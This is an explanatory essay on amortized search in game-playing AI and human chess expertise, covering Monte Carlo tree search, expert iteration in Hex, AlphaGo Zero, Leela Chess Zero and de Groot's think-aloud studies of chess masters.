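# Chess expertise and fast-and-slow thinking as models of amortized search

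## What it means to replace search with learned judgement

In amortized search, a program works through many problems slowly, and a learning algorithm fits a fast function to the results. The function can then make good decisions on new problems of the same kind with little or no new calculation. The name comes from accounting, where amortizing a cost means spreading it over many later uses. Chess is the usual example because the same thing seems to happen in people and machines. After years of working out moves slowly, a chess master often sees a good move at once. A neural network trained on the results of a search program can also choose a good move in a single step.

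Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, built a training method on this likeness. In their method, expert iteration, a fast network learns to copy the moves a slow search picks, then guides the next round of searching. They compared the network to System 1 and the search to System 2, terms from dual-process theory in psychology. In *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman (2003) describes System 1 as fast, automatic and effortless, and System 2 as slower, serial, effortful and deliberately controlled. His example of System 1 at its best is the chess master who walks past a game and declares "white mates in three" without slowing down.

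Judging whether human intuition is a fair guide to what such a network does requires evidence about both people and networks, as well as clear definitions of a few terms that are easy to confuse.

### Searching a game tree

Searching in chess means choosing a move by generating possible continuations and evaluating where they lead. The continuations form a tree with the current position at its root. Each legal move is a branch to a new position, each reply branches from there, and so on to the end of the game. Programmers measure search depth in plies. A ply is one move by one player, so a move by White and a reply by Black make two plies.

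Nobody can search the whole game tree of chess. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, which gives roughly a thousand continuations after one move by each side and 10^120 after 40. A machine that checked one continuation every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

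Shannon proposed stopping the search early and using an evaluation function to estimate numerically how good a position is without playing it out. His example function counted material (9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, 1 for a pawn), subtracted half a point for each doubled, backward or isolated pawn, and added a tenth of a point for each available move. The program then works backwards from the estimates, assuming that each side picks what is best for itself. In Shannon's small example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies leave White with +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move. Shannon also recognized that such estimates can be wrong in the middle of an exchange. Halfway through an exchange of queens, the side that has just captured appears to be a queen ahead, but it loses that advantage when the opponent recaptures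 one ply later.

Later programs learn their estimates. Given a position, a value network estimates the result of the game, and a policy network returns a probability for each legal move. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that learned to play from only the rules. AlphaZero has a single network with both outputs and uses them inside a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS).

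MCTS grows its tree unevenly, exploring promising moves more often than others. It works by repeated simulations. Each one walks down the tree from the current position until it reaches a position that the tree does not yet contain, and adds it. The program then estimates the value of that position, either with a value network or, in older versions, by playing random moves to the end of the game, and averages the estimate into the score of every move along the path. On the way down, a common rule is to choose the move $a$ in position $s$ with the largest value of

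$$\frac{r(s,a)}{n(s,a)} + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log n(s)}{n(s,a)}}$$

Here $n(s)$ is the number of visits to the position, $n(s,a)$ the number of times the search has tried the move, and $r(s,a)$ the total reward from those tries. The first term is the move's average result so far. The second term is large for moves the search has rarely tried and shrinks as it tries them more, and the constant $c$ sets this term's weight. A program with a policy network adds a bonus for moves to which the network gives high probability.

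When the simulations run out, MCTS plays the move it visited most. The visit counts also show how strongly the search preferred each move. If 10,000 simulations tried three moves 7,000, 2,500 and 500 times, the proportions are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. A policy network usually learns to match these proportions.

### Storing, learning, computing afresh

A search repeats its work when given the same position again, unless the first result was saved.

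The obvious way to avoid repeating a search is to store its result. Shannon considered a "dictionary" listing the correct move for every position, but dismissed it because it would need about 10^43 entries. Storage does work for openings, which recur. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on positions from 10 million human games. They found that 14.7% of the positions in a new set of games also appeared in the training data, most of them from the first few moves. Among 10,000 puzzle positions, the overlap was 1.33%. A player with only a dictionary would therefore have nothing to look up for most of a real game.

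What remains is to learn a function that covers positions outside the training data. This is amortized search proper: paying for many searches during training so that a learned function can later answer at little cost. The tree search whose choices the function copies is the search teacher, and the network that copies them is the apprentice. (Anthony and colleagues call the teacher the "expert", a word better kept for skilled people.)

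The term came to game playing from statistics and psychology. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) used "amortized inference" to mean doing computation in advance so that a program could later infer hidden causes from observations quickly. *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Gershman and Goodman, 2014) then argued that human brains must do something similar, because standard inference algorithms are memoryless, whereas people remember earlier inferences. For example, most viewers at first struggle to make out the dalmatian in a well-known blotchy photograph, but after finding it once they recognise it instantly.

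Their experiment asked 146 people about a hierarchy of military officers whom an enemy was trying to bribe. An officer defected with probability 0.7 if the superior had defected and 0.3 if not, and participants judged whether particular officers had defected. One of the easier questions was a component of a harder one. When the easier question came first, participants' answers to it predicted their answers to the harder one (a correlation of 0.28). When it came later, there was no such relation (−0.11). In a second experiment, people also answered the harder question faster if they had already done the component. The effect is modest, and it is closer to the dictionary than to the policy network, because people stored a partial result and reused it. *Memory as a Computational Resource* (Dasgupta and Gershman, 2021) reviews wider evidence that people reuse past computations. Explaining how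 a chess master judges positions never seen before takes a further step.

Hamrick, Bapst and colleagues (2019), in *Combining Q-Learning and Search with Amortized Value Estimates*, applied the word "amortized" to tree search. Their network learned from the values that MCTS had computed for each action, through an "amortization loss" that penalised disagreement between network and search. They objected to training a network to copy visit counts instead. If a search is short and most actions are bad, many visits go to bad actions simply because the search has to try something, and the network will then steer the next search back to them. They tested this on a chain of 11 states with 100 actions in each, many of them fatal. With small search budgets, the learner that used counts struggled to retain which actions were safe, while theirs solved most versions of the problem. With large budgets,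 where visit counts summarise the search better, both succeeded.

### The learning objective and the gap

Write $\pi_{\text{search}}(\cdot \mid s)$ for the search's distribution over moves in position $s$, and $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)$ for the distribution from a network with adjustable parameters $\theta$. Training looks for the parameters that minimise the expected divergence between the two over the training positions $D$:

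$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{search}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big], \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the distributions agree, and grows when the network gives little probability to a move that the search favoured. For the search that settled on 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, a network that outputs 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05 has a divergence of about 0.02, while one that swaps the search's first and last probabilities has a divergence of about 1.7. Since the search's distribution is fixed during fitting, minimising the divergence is equivalent to minimising the loss that Anthony and colleagues used, $-\sum_a \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s)}\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$. AlphaZero's training adds a second term for errors in predicting the game's result.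 *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) explains that move targets have a practical advantage over results, because each position's move target is available as soon as its search finishes, whereas the result is known only when the game ends.

The expectation is only over $D$, so the objective does not measure how well the network does in positions unlike those in training. Its performance there depends on how well it generalises.

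Even on familiar kinds of positions, a learned function's answer is usually worse than a fresh search would give, and this shortfall is called the amortization gap. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured a similar gap in networks that learn to compress and reconstruct images. One shared network guesses the best settings for every image, and the gap is how much a slow optimisation of each image separately can improve on those guesses. It made up just under half of the total error on handwritten digits and about 72% on a simplified set of colour photographs. The rest was the approximation gap, the error that remained even after the slow optimisation.

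Chess has a loose parallel to that second kind of error. The amortization gap is how far the apprentice network falls short of the search it learns from. It doesn't include the search's own shortfall from perfect play, so an apprentice with no gap would still reproduce the search's blunders. The gap also depends on the search budget, since the same network may match a search of 100 simulations and lose badly to one of 10,000.

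Playing strength is usually measured by Elo rating, a scale computed from game results on which a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%. Ratings from different pools of players cannot be compared directly. For example, on the website Lichess, the largest network that Ruoss and colleagues trained earned a rating of 2,299 against other programs and 2,895 against people. The Elo gap between teacher and apprentice can therefore be measured only if both play in the same pool.

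### When the investment pays

Suppose a teacher searches 100,000 training positions with 10,000 evaluations each, the batch size and search length that Anthony and colleagues used for the board game Hex. This takes a billion evaluations. If one pass through the trained network takes as much computation as one evaluation, each later decision needs 9,999 fewer evaluations than a search would. The evaluations avoided add up to a billion after about 100,000 decisions, or 2,500 games at 40 moves per game.

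The break-even point hardly depends on the length of the search. With $N$ training positions and $c$ evaluations per search, it is $Nc/(c-1)$ decisions, which is close to $N$ unless the search is very short. Even if the search is cut to 800 evaluations, the break-even point is still about 100,000 decisions. Amortization therefore saves computation once the network has chosen roughly as many moves as its teacher did.

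This calculation ignores the computation needed to fit the network, which can be large, and assumes the network's move is as good as the search's, which the amortization gap means it isn't. The upfront computation can also be far larger in practice. Ruoss and colleagues had the chess engine Stockfish score 15.3 billion pairs of position and move at 50 milliseconds each, which would take about 8,864 days if run one after another. The pairs covered about 530 million positions, so the network would have to choose around half a billion moves to save as much computation as the scoring used. (The study was testing how far a network could go without search, not trying to save computation.) Amortization saves much more when problems recur constantly. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, gives an example in which a network takes 0.4 milliseconds on a batch of problems that a solver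 needs 8 seconds to finish to the same quality, and the batch recurs at every step of a long training run.

### What "amortized" leaves open

"Amortized" describes how a policy came about. It does not tell anyone what the policy computes when it produces a move.

A network that copies search, and runs without a search program, may work by recognising patterns, but it may also use internal look-ahead, meaning information about future moves within one pass through the network. Training rewards only the match between outputs, so it can favour internal look-ahead if that improves the match. Amos's definitions already allow for something close to this, because they count two kinds of model as amortized: a "fully-amortized" model, which maps a problem straight to an answer, and a "semi-amortized" one, which runs a solver as part of the learned model.

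*Deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, raises the same possibility for neural networks in general. Its author contrasts direct optimization, which works out a response on the spot, with amortized optimization, but concedes in a postscript that a network may best imitate a direct optimizer by containing one. The author doubts that current networks contain a powerful one, because a single pass has a fixed length and no way to branch. A commenter replied that the space of such networks is surprisingly large and that nobody really knows what direct optimization requires of an architecture. Settling the question requires looking inside trained networks.

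In people, too, a lack of effort doesn't show that recognition has replaced search. Kahneman sorts mental processes into System 1 and System 2 chiefly by effort, which reflects how hard the thinking feels and how much capacity it leaves for other tasks. A chess player who finds a move in one second without strain may have recognised it, or may have done a short calculation so practised that they no longer notice it.

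### What the theory predicts about chess players

If human chess skill is amortized search, strong players did most of the work during earlier practice, so they should lose fairly little strength when they have only seconds to think. Playing well at speed is weak evidence for this on its own, since a player who calculated faster than everyone else would also do well.

Skill should also depend on familiar patterns. In their review, *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026) contrast a slow system, which simulates consequences and can find good actions even in new situations, with a fast one that needs previous experience. A master who relies on the fast system should lose much of their advantage in positions that could not have come from normal play, while one who relies on calculation should keep more of it.

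The most telling prediction is that learned judgement will make a characteristic kind of mistake. A learned function gives similar answers to similar inputs, so it should offer the usual move in a position that resembles a hundred others but differs in one important detail. Kahneman reports an everyday example in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Half of a group of Princeton students said that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. Most people are drawn to the same wrong answer, though a moment's checking corrects it, and pure calculation would not be expected to produce this pattern of errors.

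Planning depth is a poor test of whether learned judgement has replaced search, though it seems the natural one. It is the number of moves ahead a player considers, as reported aloud by the player or inferred from a model fitted to the player's moves. One might expect amortization to reduce it, since a player who already sees the move has no need to look further. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a "plan-until-habit" scheme in which a person searches to some depth and then uses stored values for whatever lies beyond. The better those values are, the sooner the search can stop. Anthony and colleagues also note that a value network reduces the depth a search needs.

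A policy network narrows the search, which can make it deeper. A player who has time for about a thousand positions and considers all 30 moves at every turn can look two plies ahead. If intuition rules out all but three moves at every turn, the same effort reaches six plies. AlphaZero examined 80 thousand positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million and lost none of their 100 games, which Silver and colleagues attribute to its concentrating on the most promising lines. The theory therefore fits both a master who barely looks ahead and one who looks further ahead than other players. To interpret a player's search depth, we also need to know how many alternatives the player considered and have some measure of how good the first one was.

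## Expert iteration: training a fast network on the results of slow search

Two groups independently developed expert iteration in 2017. Anthony and colleagues at University College London named the method and applied it to the board game Hex. Researchers at the AI company DeepMind applied it to Go.

### The argument from human learning

Anthony and colleagues drew on dual-process theory from psychology in developing the method. They argue that a person learning a hard planning task, such as a board game, uses both fast intuition and slow, deliberate analysis. Intuition quickly picks out interesting lines of play, which makes the analysis more effective. Repeated deep study gradually improves the intuition, which in turn strengthens later analysis.

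*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* points out that the deep reinforcement learning of the time, in which neural networks learned from rewards, lacked half of this loop. REINFORCE and DQN, two standard methods, train a network that picks each action without looking ahead. The network resembles System 1, but nothing in the training resembles a System 2 that could suggest better actions, so the network has to discover good plans as well as generalise them. Expert iteration uses a tree search to discover the plans.

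| In a person | In expert iteration |
|---|---|
| Intuition (System 1) | The policy network, or apprentice |
| Deliberate analysis (System 2) | The tree search, or teacher |
| Studying examples until intuition improves | Training the network to imitate the search |
| Letting better intuition guide later analysis | Using the network to direct the next search |

The paper by Anthony and colleagues offers little support for the left-hand column. For the two systems, it cites a 1984 article by the psychologist Jonathan Evans on heuristic and analytic processes in reasoning, and Kahneman's 2003 article. It cites nothing for the claim that study and intuition strengthen each other in a loop, and none of its 21 references is a study of chess players. One of the paper's three NIPS reviewers particularly liked the link to human thinking, and none of them asked for evidence of it.

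The algorithm can be judged without that evidence, by how well its programs play. But the account of human learning is a premise of the paper, and all the paper's experiments are on programs.

### The loop, line by line

Write $\hat\pi_i$ for the apprentice after round $i$ and $\pi^*_i$ for the teacher built from it. The published algorithm has eight lines:

1. Choose an initial apprentice, $\hat\pi_0$. It need not know anything about the game.
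2. Build the first teacher, $\pi^*_0$, from a tree search and this apprentice.
3. Start round $i$, unless the maximum number of rounds has passed.
4. Let the previous apprentice, $\hat\pi_{i-1}$, play against itself, and collect a set of positions $S_i$ from its games.
5. Run the previous teacher, $\pi^*_{i-1}$, in each of those positions. Pair every position with the search's result to make a dataset $D_i$.
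6. Train a new apprentice, $\hat\pi_i$, to imitate the results in $D_i$.
7. Build a new teacher, $\pi^*_i$, by putting the new apprentice inside the tree search.
8. End the round and go back to line 3.

In line 4, the apprentice generates the positions and the teacher supplies the moves to copy. This takes little compute because the network plays quickly. It also produces the kinds of position that the network will meet when it plays for itself. A network trained only on its teacher's games would have no examples of what to do after its own mistakes.

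Line 7 distinguishes the method from ordinary imitation learning, where the teacher stays the same and its ability limits what a student can gain by copying. Here the teacher improves whenever the apprentice does. According to Anthony and colleagues, the pace depends on how much stronger the search plays than the network inside it, which limits how strong the next apprentice can be, and on how close the next apprentice gets to that limit. If the search stopped improving on its own network, the apprentice would have nothing more to learn from it.

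Nearly all the computing time goes into line 5, because searching a position takes orders of magnitude longer than training on it. The searches don't depend on each other, so many machines can share them, and each result takes up less than a kilobyte. Discarding the old results every round is still wasteful, so the paper also describes an "online" version that keeps them and adds a smaller batch each time. Without line 7, the online version is DAgger, an existing imitation-learning method.

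### What the network copies

The simplest thing to copy is the move that the search finally plays, $a^*$. Anthony and colleagues call this the chosen-action target. Its loss in position $s$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAT}} = -\log \pi(a^*\mid s)$$

Guo and colleagues had used this target in 2014 to copy a Monte Carlo tree search that played Atari video games. Their network trained on 800,000 of the search's moves but still played far worse than the search.

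The alternative that Anthony and colleagues propose is the tree-policy target, the full set of visit shares. With $\pi_{\text{search}}(a\mid s)$ for the share of move $a$, as before, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TPT}} = -\sum_a \pi_{\text{search}}(a\mid s)\,\log \pi(a\mid s)$$

Suppose a search gives three moves visit shares of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The chosen-action loss is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. The tree-policy loss is 0.70 × 0.916 + 0.25 × 0.916 + 0.05 × 1.609, or about 0.95.

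The two totals are similar, but the two targets train the network differently. A policy network usually uses the softmax function to convert each move's raw score into a probability. Training then adjusts each score in proportion to the target minus the current probability. The chosen-action target is 1, 0, 0, so the adjustments are +0.6, −0.4 and −0.2. The second move's score is lowered twice as much as the third's, even though the second move received five times as many visits. With the tree-policy target, the adjustments are +0.30, −0.15 and −0.15, and they shrink to zero as the network approaches 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, whereas the chosen-action adjustments continue until the first move has all the probability.

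The targets also penalize mistakes differently. Suppose network A outputs 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 and network B outputs 0.4, 0.1, 0.5. Both would play the wrong move, but A would play the search's second choice, while B would play a move that the search rarely tried. The chosen-action loss is 0.92 for both networks, but the tree-policy loss is 0.93 for A and 1.25 for B.

Anthony and colleagues call this property cost-sensitivity. When two moves are about equally good, the search divides its visits between them, and the network is penalized little for confusing them. The network can give up some accuracy on unimportant choices to be more accurate on critical ones. Cost-sensitivity matters even more in a loop, because the next search will use the network's probabilities for every move, including moves the current search would never play.

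### How the network guides the next search

The usual MCTS score for a move, its average result plus the exploration term, is called UCT. To this, Anthony and colleagues add a bonus based on the apprentice's probability for the move:

$$\text{UCT}(s,a) + w\,\frac{\hat\pi(a\mid s)}{n(s,a)+1}$$

They found that a weight of $w = 100$ worked well. A move with probability 0.4 then has a bonus of 40 before its first visit, 4 after 9 visits, 0.4 after 99 and about 0.04 after 1,000. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, a move's average result can't exceed 1, so the bonus dominates at first, but after 1,000 visits it is worth only about four percentage points of winning chances. The network therefore influences the search most at the start, and the simulation results gradually become more important. Anthony and colleagues compare this to human players correcting inaccurate intuitions by looking ahead.

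The original UCT formula makes the search try every move in the current position at least once, even one that the network rates poorly, but such a move may not get many more visits. A move with probability 0.01 has a bonus of 0.5 after one visit, while a move with probability 0.4 needs 79 visits before its bonus falls that far. The tuned search widened the difference by first sharpening the network's probabilities, in effect raising each to the tenth power and rescaling. This turns 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 into almost exactly 0.5, 0.5 and 0.0005.

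The search can also use a value network. Training one without severe overfitting required results from more than 100,000 independent positions, and playing that many games with the full search would have taken too much compute. The value network instead learned from games that the apprentice played alone, which take little compute, and the search averaged its estimates with the results of random playouts.

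### Experiments in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagonal cells. Black tries to connect the top edge to the bottom, and White the left edge to the right. Only one can succeed, and a program can play out a game very quickly, so Hex suits Monte Carlo tree search. Anthony and colleagues used a 9 by 9 board. Their plain search ran 10,000 simulations per move and finished each one with random moves.

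The first experiment compared the two training targets. The plain search chose moves in 100,000 positions, each from a different game to keep them independent, and one network learned from each kind of target. The networks predicted the search's move about equally well, with error rates of 47.0% for the chosen-action network and 47.7% for the tree-policy network. Yet the tree-policy network was 50 ± 13 Elo points stronger, which corresponds to scoring about 57% against the other. Since it made slightly more errors, those errors must have been less serious, as the loss was designed to achieve.

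The network then played games that supplied three more batches of 100,000 positions. Adding the search's results for those positions to the training data raised the network's strength by another 120 Elo points. It won 87 of 162 games (54%) against the search it had copied. Chance alone could move the score of such a match by about 8 percentage points either way, so the network was not clearly better. But one pass through it played about as well as 10,000 simulations, so the amortization gap in playing strength had more or less closed on this board and at this search budget.

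This gap was easy to close because a search that relies on random playouts is a fairly weak teacher. The network could also have achieved its 87 wins either by recognising familiar shapes or by using internal look-ahead, and the score can't distinguish between the two.

Adding the network to the search made a much bigger difference. With the same number of simulations, the guided search won 97% of its games against the plain one, a lead of about 600 Elo points. A conference reviewer objected that this comparison was unfair because network evaluations take time, and asked for a match at equal time. The published paper does not report one, but its other results allow an estimate. The network made the search about half as fast, and doubling the plain search's simulations let it win only 56% of its games against the original version, a gain of about 42 Elo points. Giving the plain search equal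 time would therefore have closed only a small part of the gap.

Next, the authors compared expert iteration with REINFORCE, which adjusts a network by making moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. Each method started from the best imitation network, and the authors averaged five training runs. They tried expert iteration in three forms:

- The batch form ran three rounds, with 243,000 new search results in each.
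- One online form added 24,300 results per round and trained on the latest 243,000.
- The other online form kept all its results and enlarged the dataset by 10% each round.

Expert iteration produced stronger networks faster than REINFORCE, improved in every round and varied little between runs. The online forms did substantially better than the batch form, and keeping all the data seemed to help slightly. The paper suggests that training was stable because the search considers several replies to each move, which stops the network from learning tricks that work only against its current opponent. The paper measures training time in network evaluations, which leaves out the random playouts that only expert iteration needs, so the comparison somewhat favors expert iteration.

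A longer run tested whether the loop keeps working. It used only a policy network until it had collected about 550,000 positions, then added value estimates and collected another 7.4 million search results. A version without value estimates, trained for the same length of time, ended up significantly weaker. Late in the run, the apprentice playing alone, using a single pass through its network, comfortably beat teachers from earlier in training, which used a full search guided by earlier networks. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that a network can learn from search results and then help search produce better ones.

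Finally, the trained program used 10,000 simulations per move in games against MoHex 1.0. Versions of MoHex had won every Hex tournament at the Computer Games Olympiad since 2009, with the help of a hand-built theorem prover that discards provably inferior moves.

| MoHex 1.0 setting | Games won by expert iteration |
|---|---|
| 10,000 simulations per move | 75.3% |
| 100,000 simulations per move | 59.3% |
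| 4 seconds per move, with a separate solver running in parallel | 55.6% |

Expert iteration needed about 0.3 seconds per move on the machine used in the paper. It started with only the rules of Hex, and its training curves were still rising.

MoHex 1.0 was not the strongest Hex program, however. An earlier version of the paper named the opponent as MoHex 2.0, an error that a later version corrected and attributed to out-of-date documentation. MoHex 2.0 is about 250 Elo points stronger than MoHex 1.0 on an 11 by 11 board, and usually slightly less than that on smaller boards. A score of 75.3% corresponds to a lead of only about 190 points. "Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search" concludes that its program was competitive with the best search programs, but leaves open whether it was better, particularly on the larger boards used in tournaments.

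### AlphaGo Zero

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, presented DeepMind's version of expert iteration, AlphaGo Zero, later in 2017. DeepMind's earlier program, AlphaGo, had also combined neural networks with tree search, and a second reviewer of the paper by Anthony and colleagues had asked how expert iteration differed from it. The main difference is that expert iteration, as in AlphaGo Zero, trains the network on the results of the search. AlphaGo's policy network first learned to predict human moves and then improved through a form of REINFORCE. The search used this network during games, but the network never learned from the search.

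AlphaGo Zero started with a random network and played against itself, running 1,600 simulations for every move. For each position $s$, the program stored the search's distribution over moves and the eventual winner $z$, recorded as +1 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move. It then trained a single network, with outputs for both policy and value $v$, to minimise

$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_{\text{search}}(a\mid s)\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s) + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

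The first term penalises errors in predicting the winner. The second is the tree-policy loss from the Hex experiments. The third discourages large parameter values, which limits overfitting. The improved network then guided the next games.

Its search also used a slightly different bonus, proportional to the network's probability for a move times

$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where $N(s,a)$ is the number of visits to the move and the sum covers all moves in the position. As in Hex, visiting a move reduces its bonus. But visiting other moves raises it. The bonus of an untried move quadruples as the total goes from 100 visits to 1,600, so the search tends to come back to moves it has neglected.

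The algorithm does not depend on dual-process theory being right. Silver and colleagues explain the loop without psychology, as a form of policy iteration, a classic algorithm that alternates between estimating how good a policy is and using the estimate to improve it. Search improves the policy, and the results of games played with search provide the estimate. Anthony and colleagues also note that their method becomes a version of policy iteration with one choice of teacher.

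In an appendix, Anthony and colleagues list how their version differs from DeepMind's. The main differences, with a few details from Silver and colleagues, are as follows:

| | Expert iteration in Hex | AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Training positions | Independent samples | Every position from every game |
| Results that train the value output | Games played by the network alone | Games played with search |
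| Evaluation of new positions during search | Random playouts, later combined with a value network | Value network only |
| Network | 13 convolutional layers | Up to 79 layers |
| Start of training | Plain search, then a policy network, then a value network as well | Random network |
| Test before a new network takes over | None | Must win more than 55% of 400 games |
| Exploration of unlikely moves | At least one visit to every move in the current position | Random noise in the network's probabilities for those moves |

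Many of these differences are due to computing resources. AlphaGo Zero used about 100,000 times as much computation in training as Anthony and colleagues did, so playing millions of complete games with search was practical. Anthony and colleagues did not have enough computation to test each new network, and found that they did not need to.

After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of the program, Silver and Hassabis (2017) attribute this to many rounds of training, each of which made the system slightly stronger and its games slightly better.

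In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on the moves of skilled human players. This network predicted professional players' moves better than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. The researchers suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy qualitatively different from human play.

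AlphaGo Zero also learned things in a different order from people. In a Go "ladder", one player chases a group of stones in a zigzag that can cross the whole board. Ladders are among the first things human beginners learn, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training. This is a weak reason to doubt that the loop retraces the way people learn, because beginners usually have ladders explained to them, whereas AlphaGo Zero had to discover them on its own.

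### Visit counts in Leela Chess Zero

AlphaZero's best-known descendant in chess is Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that gets much of its computing power from volunteers. The project's *Lc0 training* (2018) describes the training cycle: the current network plays against itself, the project collects a batch of games (32,000 at the time) and trains the network on them, and the updated network starts the next batch.

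The training target is still the one from the Hex experiments. Leela's policy output learns to match the search's visit shares in each position, and its value output learns to predict the result of the game (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*). The search now varies in length, stopping once further visits barely change the shares. This took a median of between 800 and 900 visits when Sandmann and colleagues ran the search on chess puzzles.

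Developers can also skip most of the loop by reusing old search results. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a new network on stored games from an April 2024 Leela run that searched 600 positions per move. The new network became stronger than the one that had guided those searches. In early experiments, they also found that the type of network used to guide the search made almost no difference. They concluded that the strength of the system that generated the games matters far more than the design of its network.

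More rounds of self-play training do not guarantee a stronger network. In *Lc0 Status Update*, Jung (2026) relays a report from Leela's developers that they tried putting BT4, one of their large networks, back into the self-play loop, and every attempt only matched the strength they already had.

Even a well-trained network can choose a different move from the search it learned to copy. Sandmann and colleagues selected 8,648 puzzles in which a Leela network, playing without search, chose the wrong first move. They ran the search used in its training on the same positions, and on average it gave 93% of its visits to the correct move. The network had learned from similar searches but generalised wrongly to these puzzles, which had probably never come up in training. If they had, the training target would have been right almost every time.

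## What chess players say while they choose a move

Psychologists have asked chess players to talk while they think, and then counted the moves they mention. They can't switch off a player's search to see which moves the player would choose without it, as programmers can with a network.

Most later think-aloud studies of chess players build on *Thought and Choice in Chess* by Adriaan de Groot (1965), a translation of the doctoral thesis he published in Dutch in 1946. De Groot ran his think-aloud sessions between 1938 and 1943, when he was a psychology student and an active international player.

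### De Groot's sessions

Twenty-two players took part. Six were grandmasters, including the world champions Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe. The others were four masters, two women's champions of the Netherlands, five leading Amsterdam players and five weaker club players. Some sessions took place during a tournament in the Netherlands in 1938, and others on the ships that carried players to and from Buenos Aires in 1939.

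De Groot set up an unfamiliar position, nearly always from a real game, and asked the player to choose a move as if the game were their own. He asked players to say everything that came to mind, including ideas that failed. He had no tape recorder, so he wrote their words down by hand. A session ended only when the player moved a piece, because quite a few players announced a move and then went on thinking.

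De Groot gave position A, the one he used most, to 19 players. White can win by force with a move that gives up a bishop for a knight. According to de Groot, most of the weaker players found it harder to take this move seriously than to calculate its consequences, because the bishop looks like a strong attacking piece. Many of them never mentioned the move. A program whose policy network gave the right move almost no probability could fail in a similar way. Position B was an endgame that called for a long-term plan, and position C was a tactically complicated position in which players made many more calculation errors.

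To compare the transcripts, de Groot counted "fresh starts", the times a player went back to the position on the board and began again with either a new move or one already discussed. One club player on position A made ten fresh starts but considered only four different first moves. The player looked at a knight capture three times in a row, then a pawn move, a rook move, the knight capture again, a bishop move, the pawn move again, and the bishop move twice more. After 16 minutes the player chose the bishop move.

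This was fairly typical. Across the main series, players averaged about nine fresh starts and four or five different first moves. Position A has 56 legal moves, but the 19 players together mentioned only 22 of them.

De Groot divided the process into four phases. In the first, orientation, players assessed the material, the threats and the general character of the position. Then they explored a few moves briefly, investigated one or two of them more thoroughly, and finally tried to prove to themselves that their favourite was better than the rest. Orientation took nearly a quarter of the time, about three minutes. De Groot warned that this was largely a product of the experiment, because in a real game a player already knows the position from the previous move.

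De Groot was particularly interested in how often players returned to the same move. The Dutch master Nico Cortlever spent 15 minutes on position B, torn between attacking the enemy king and blocking the enemy pawns. He started analyzing one rook move five separate times, with six other moves in between, and then played it. De Groot called this progressive deepening, because a player who returns to a move usually examines it further or more broadly than before. Monte Carlo tree search returns to promising moves in much the same way.

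### Grandmasters and experts on position A

De Groot's stronger players found better moves than the weaker ones but did not calculate deeper, though he had expected both. He mainly compared five grandmasters with five experts, a rating class just below master (roughly 2000 to 2200 Elo). *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited* (Gobet, 1998) gives the averages, with Gobet's own ratings of the moves. Average depth is an estimate by the psychologist Dennis Holding, who divided the number of positions by the number of fresh starts.

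| Position A | Grandmasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the chosen move (5 = winning) | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Minutes taken | 9.6 | 12.8 |
| Positions considered | 35.0 | 30.8 |
| Deepest line, in plies | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| Average depth, in plies | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| Different first moves | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Fresh starts | 6.6 | 6.4 |

The experts' ratings clustered so closely around 2.6 that none of them can have found the winning move, even though they searched about as far as the grandmasters and took longer.

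De Groot concluded that the difference lay in what players saw at the start. He argued that years of play give a master a large, finely sorted stock of experience, so that a new position looks like a familiar type that can be handled in a familiar way. The master therefore begins thinking at a higher level. In his view, Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. De Groot tested the idea by showing players positions for a few seconds and asking them to recall the pieces. This experiment later became more famous than the thinking-aloud study.

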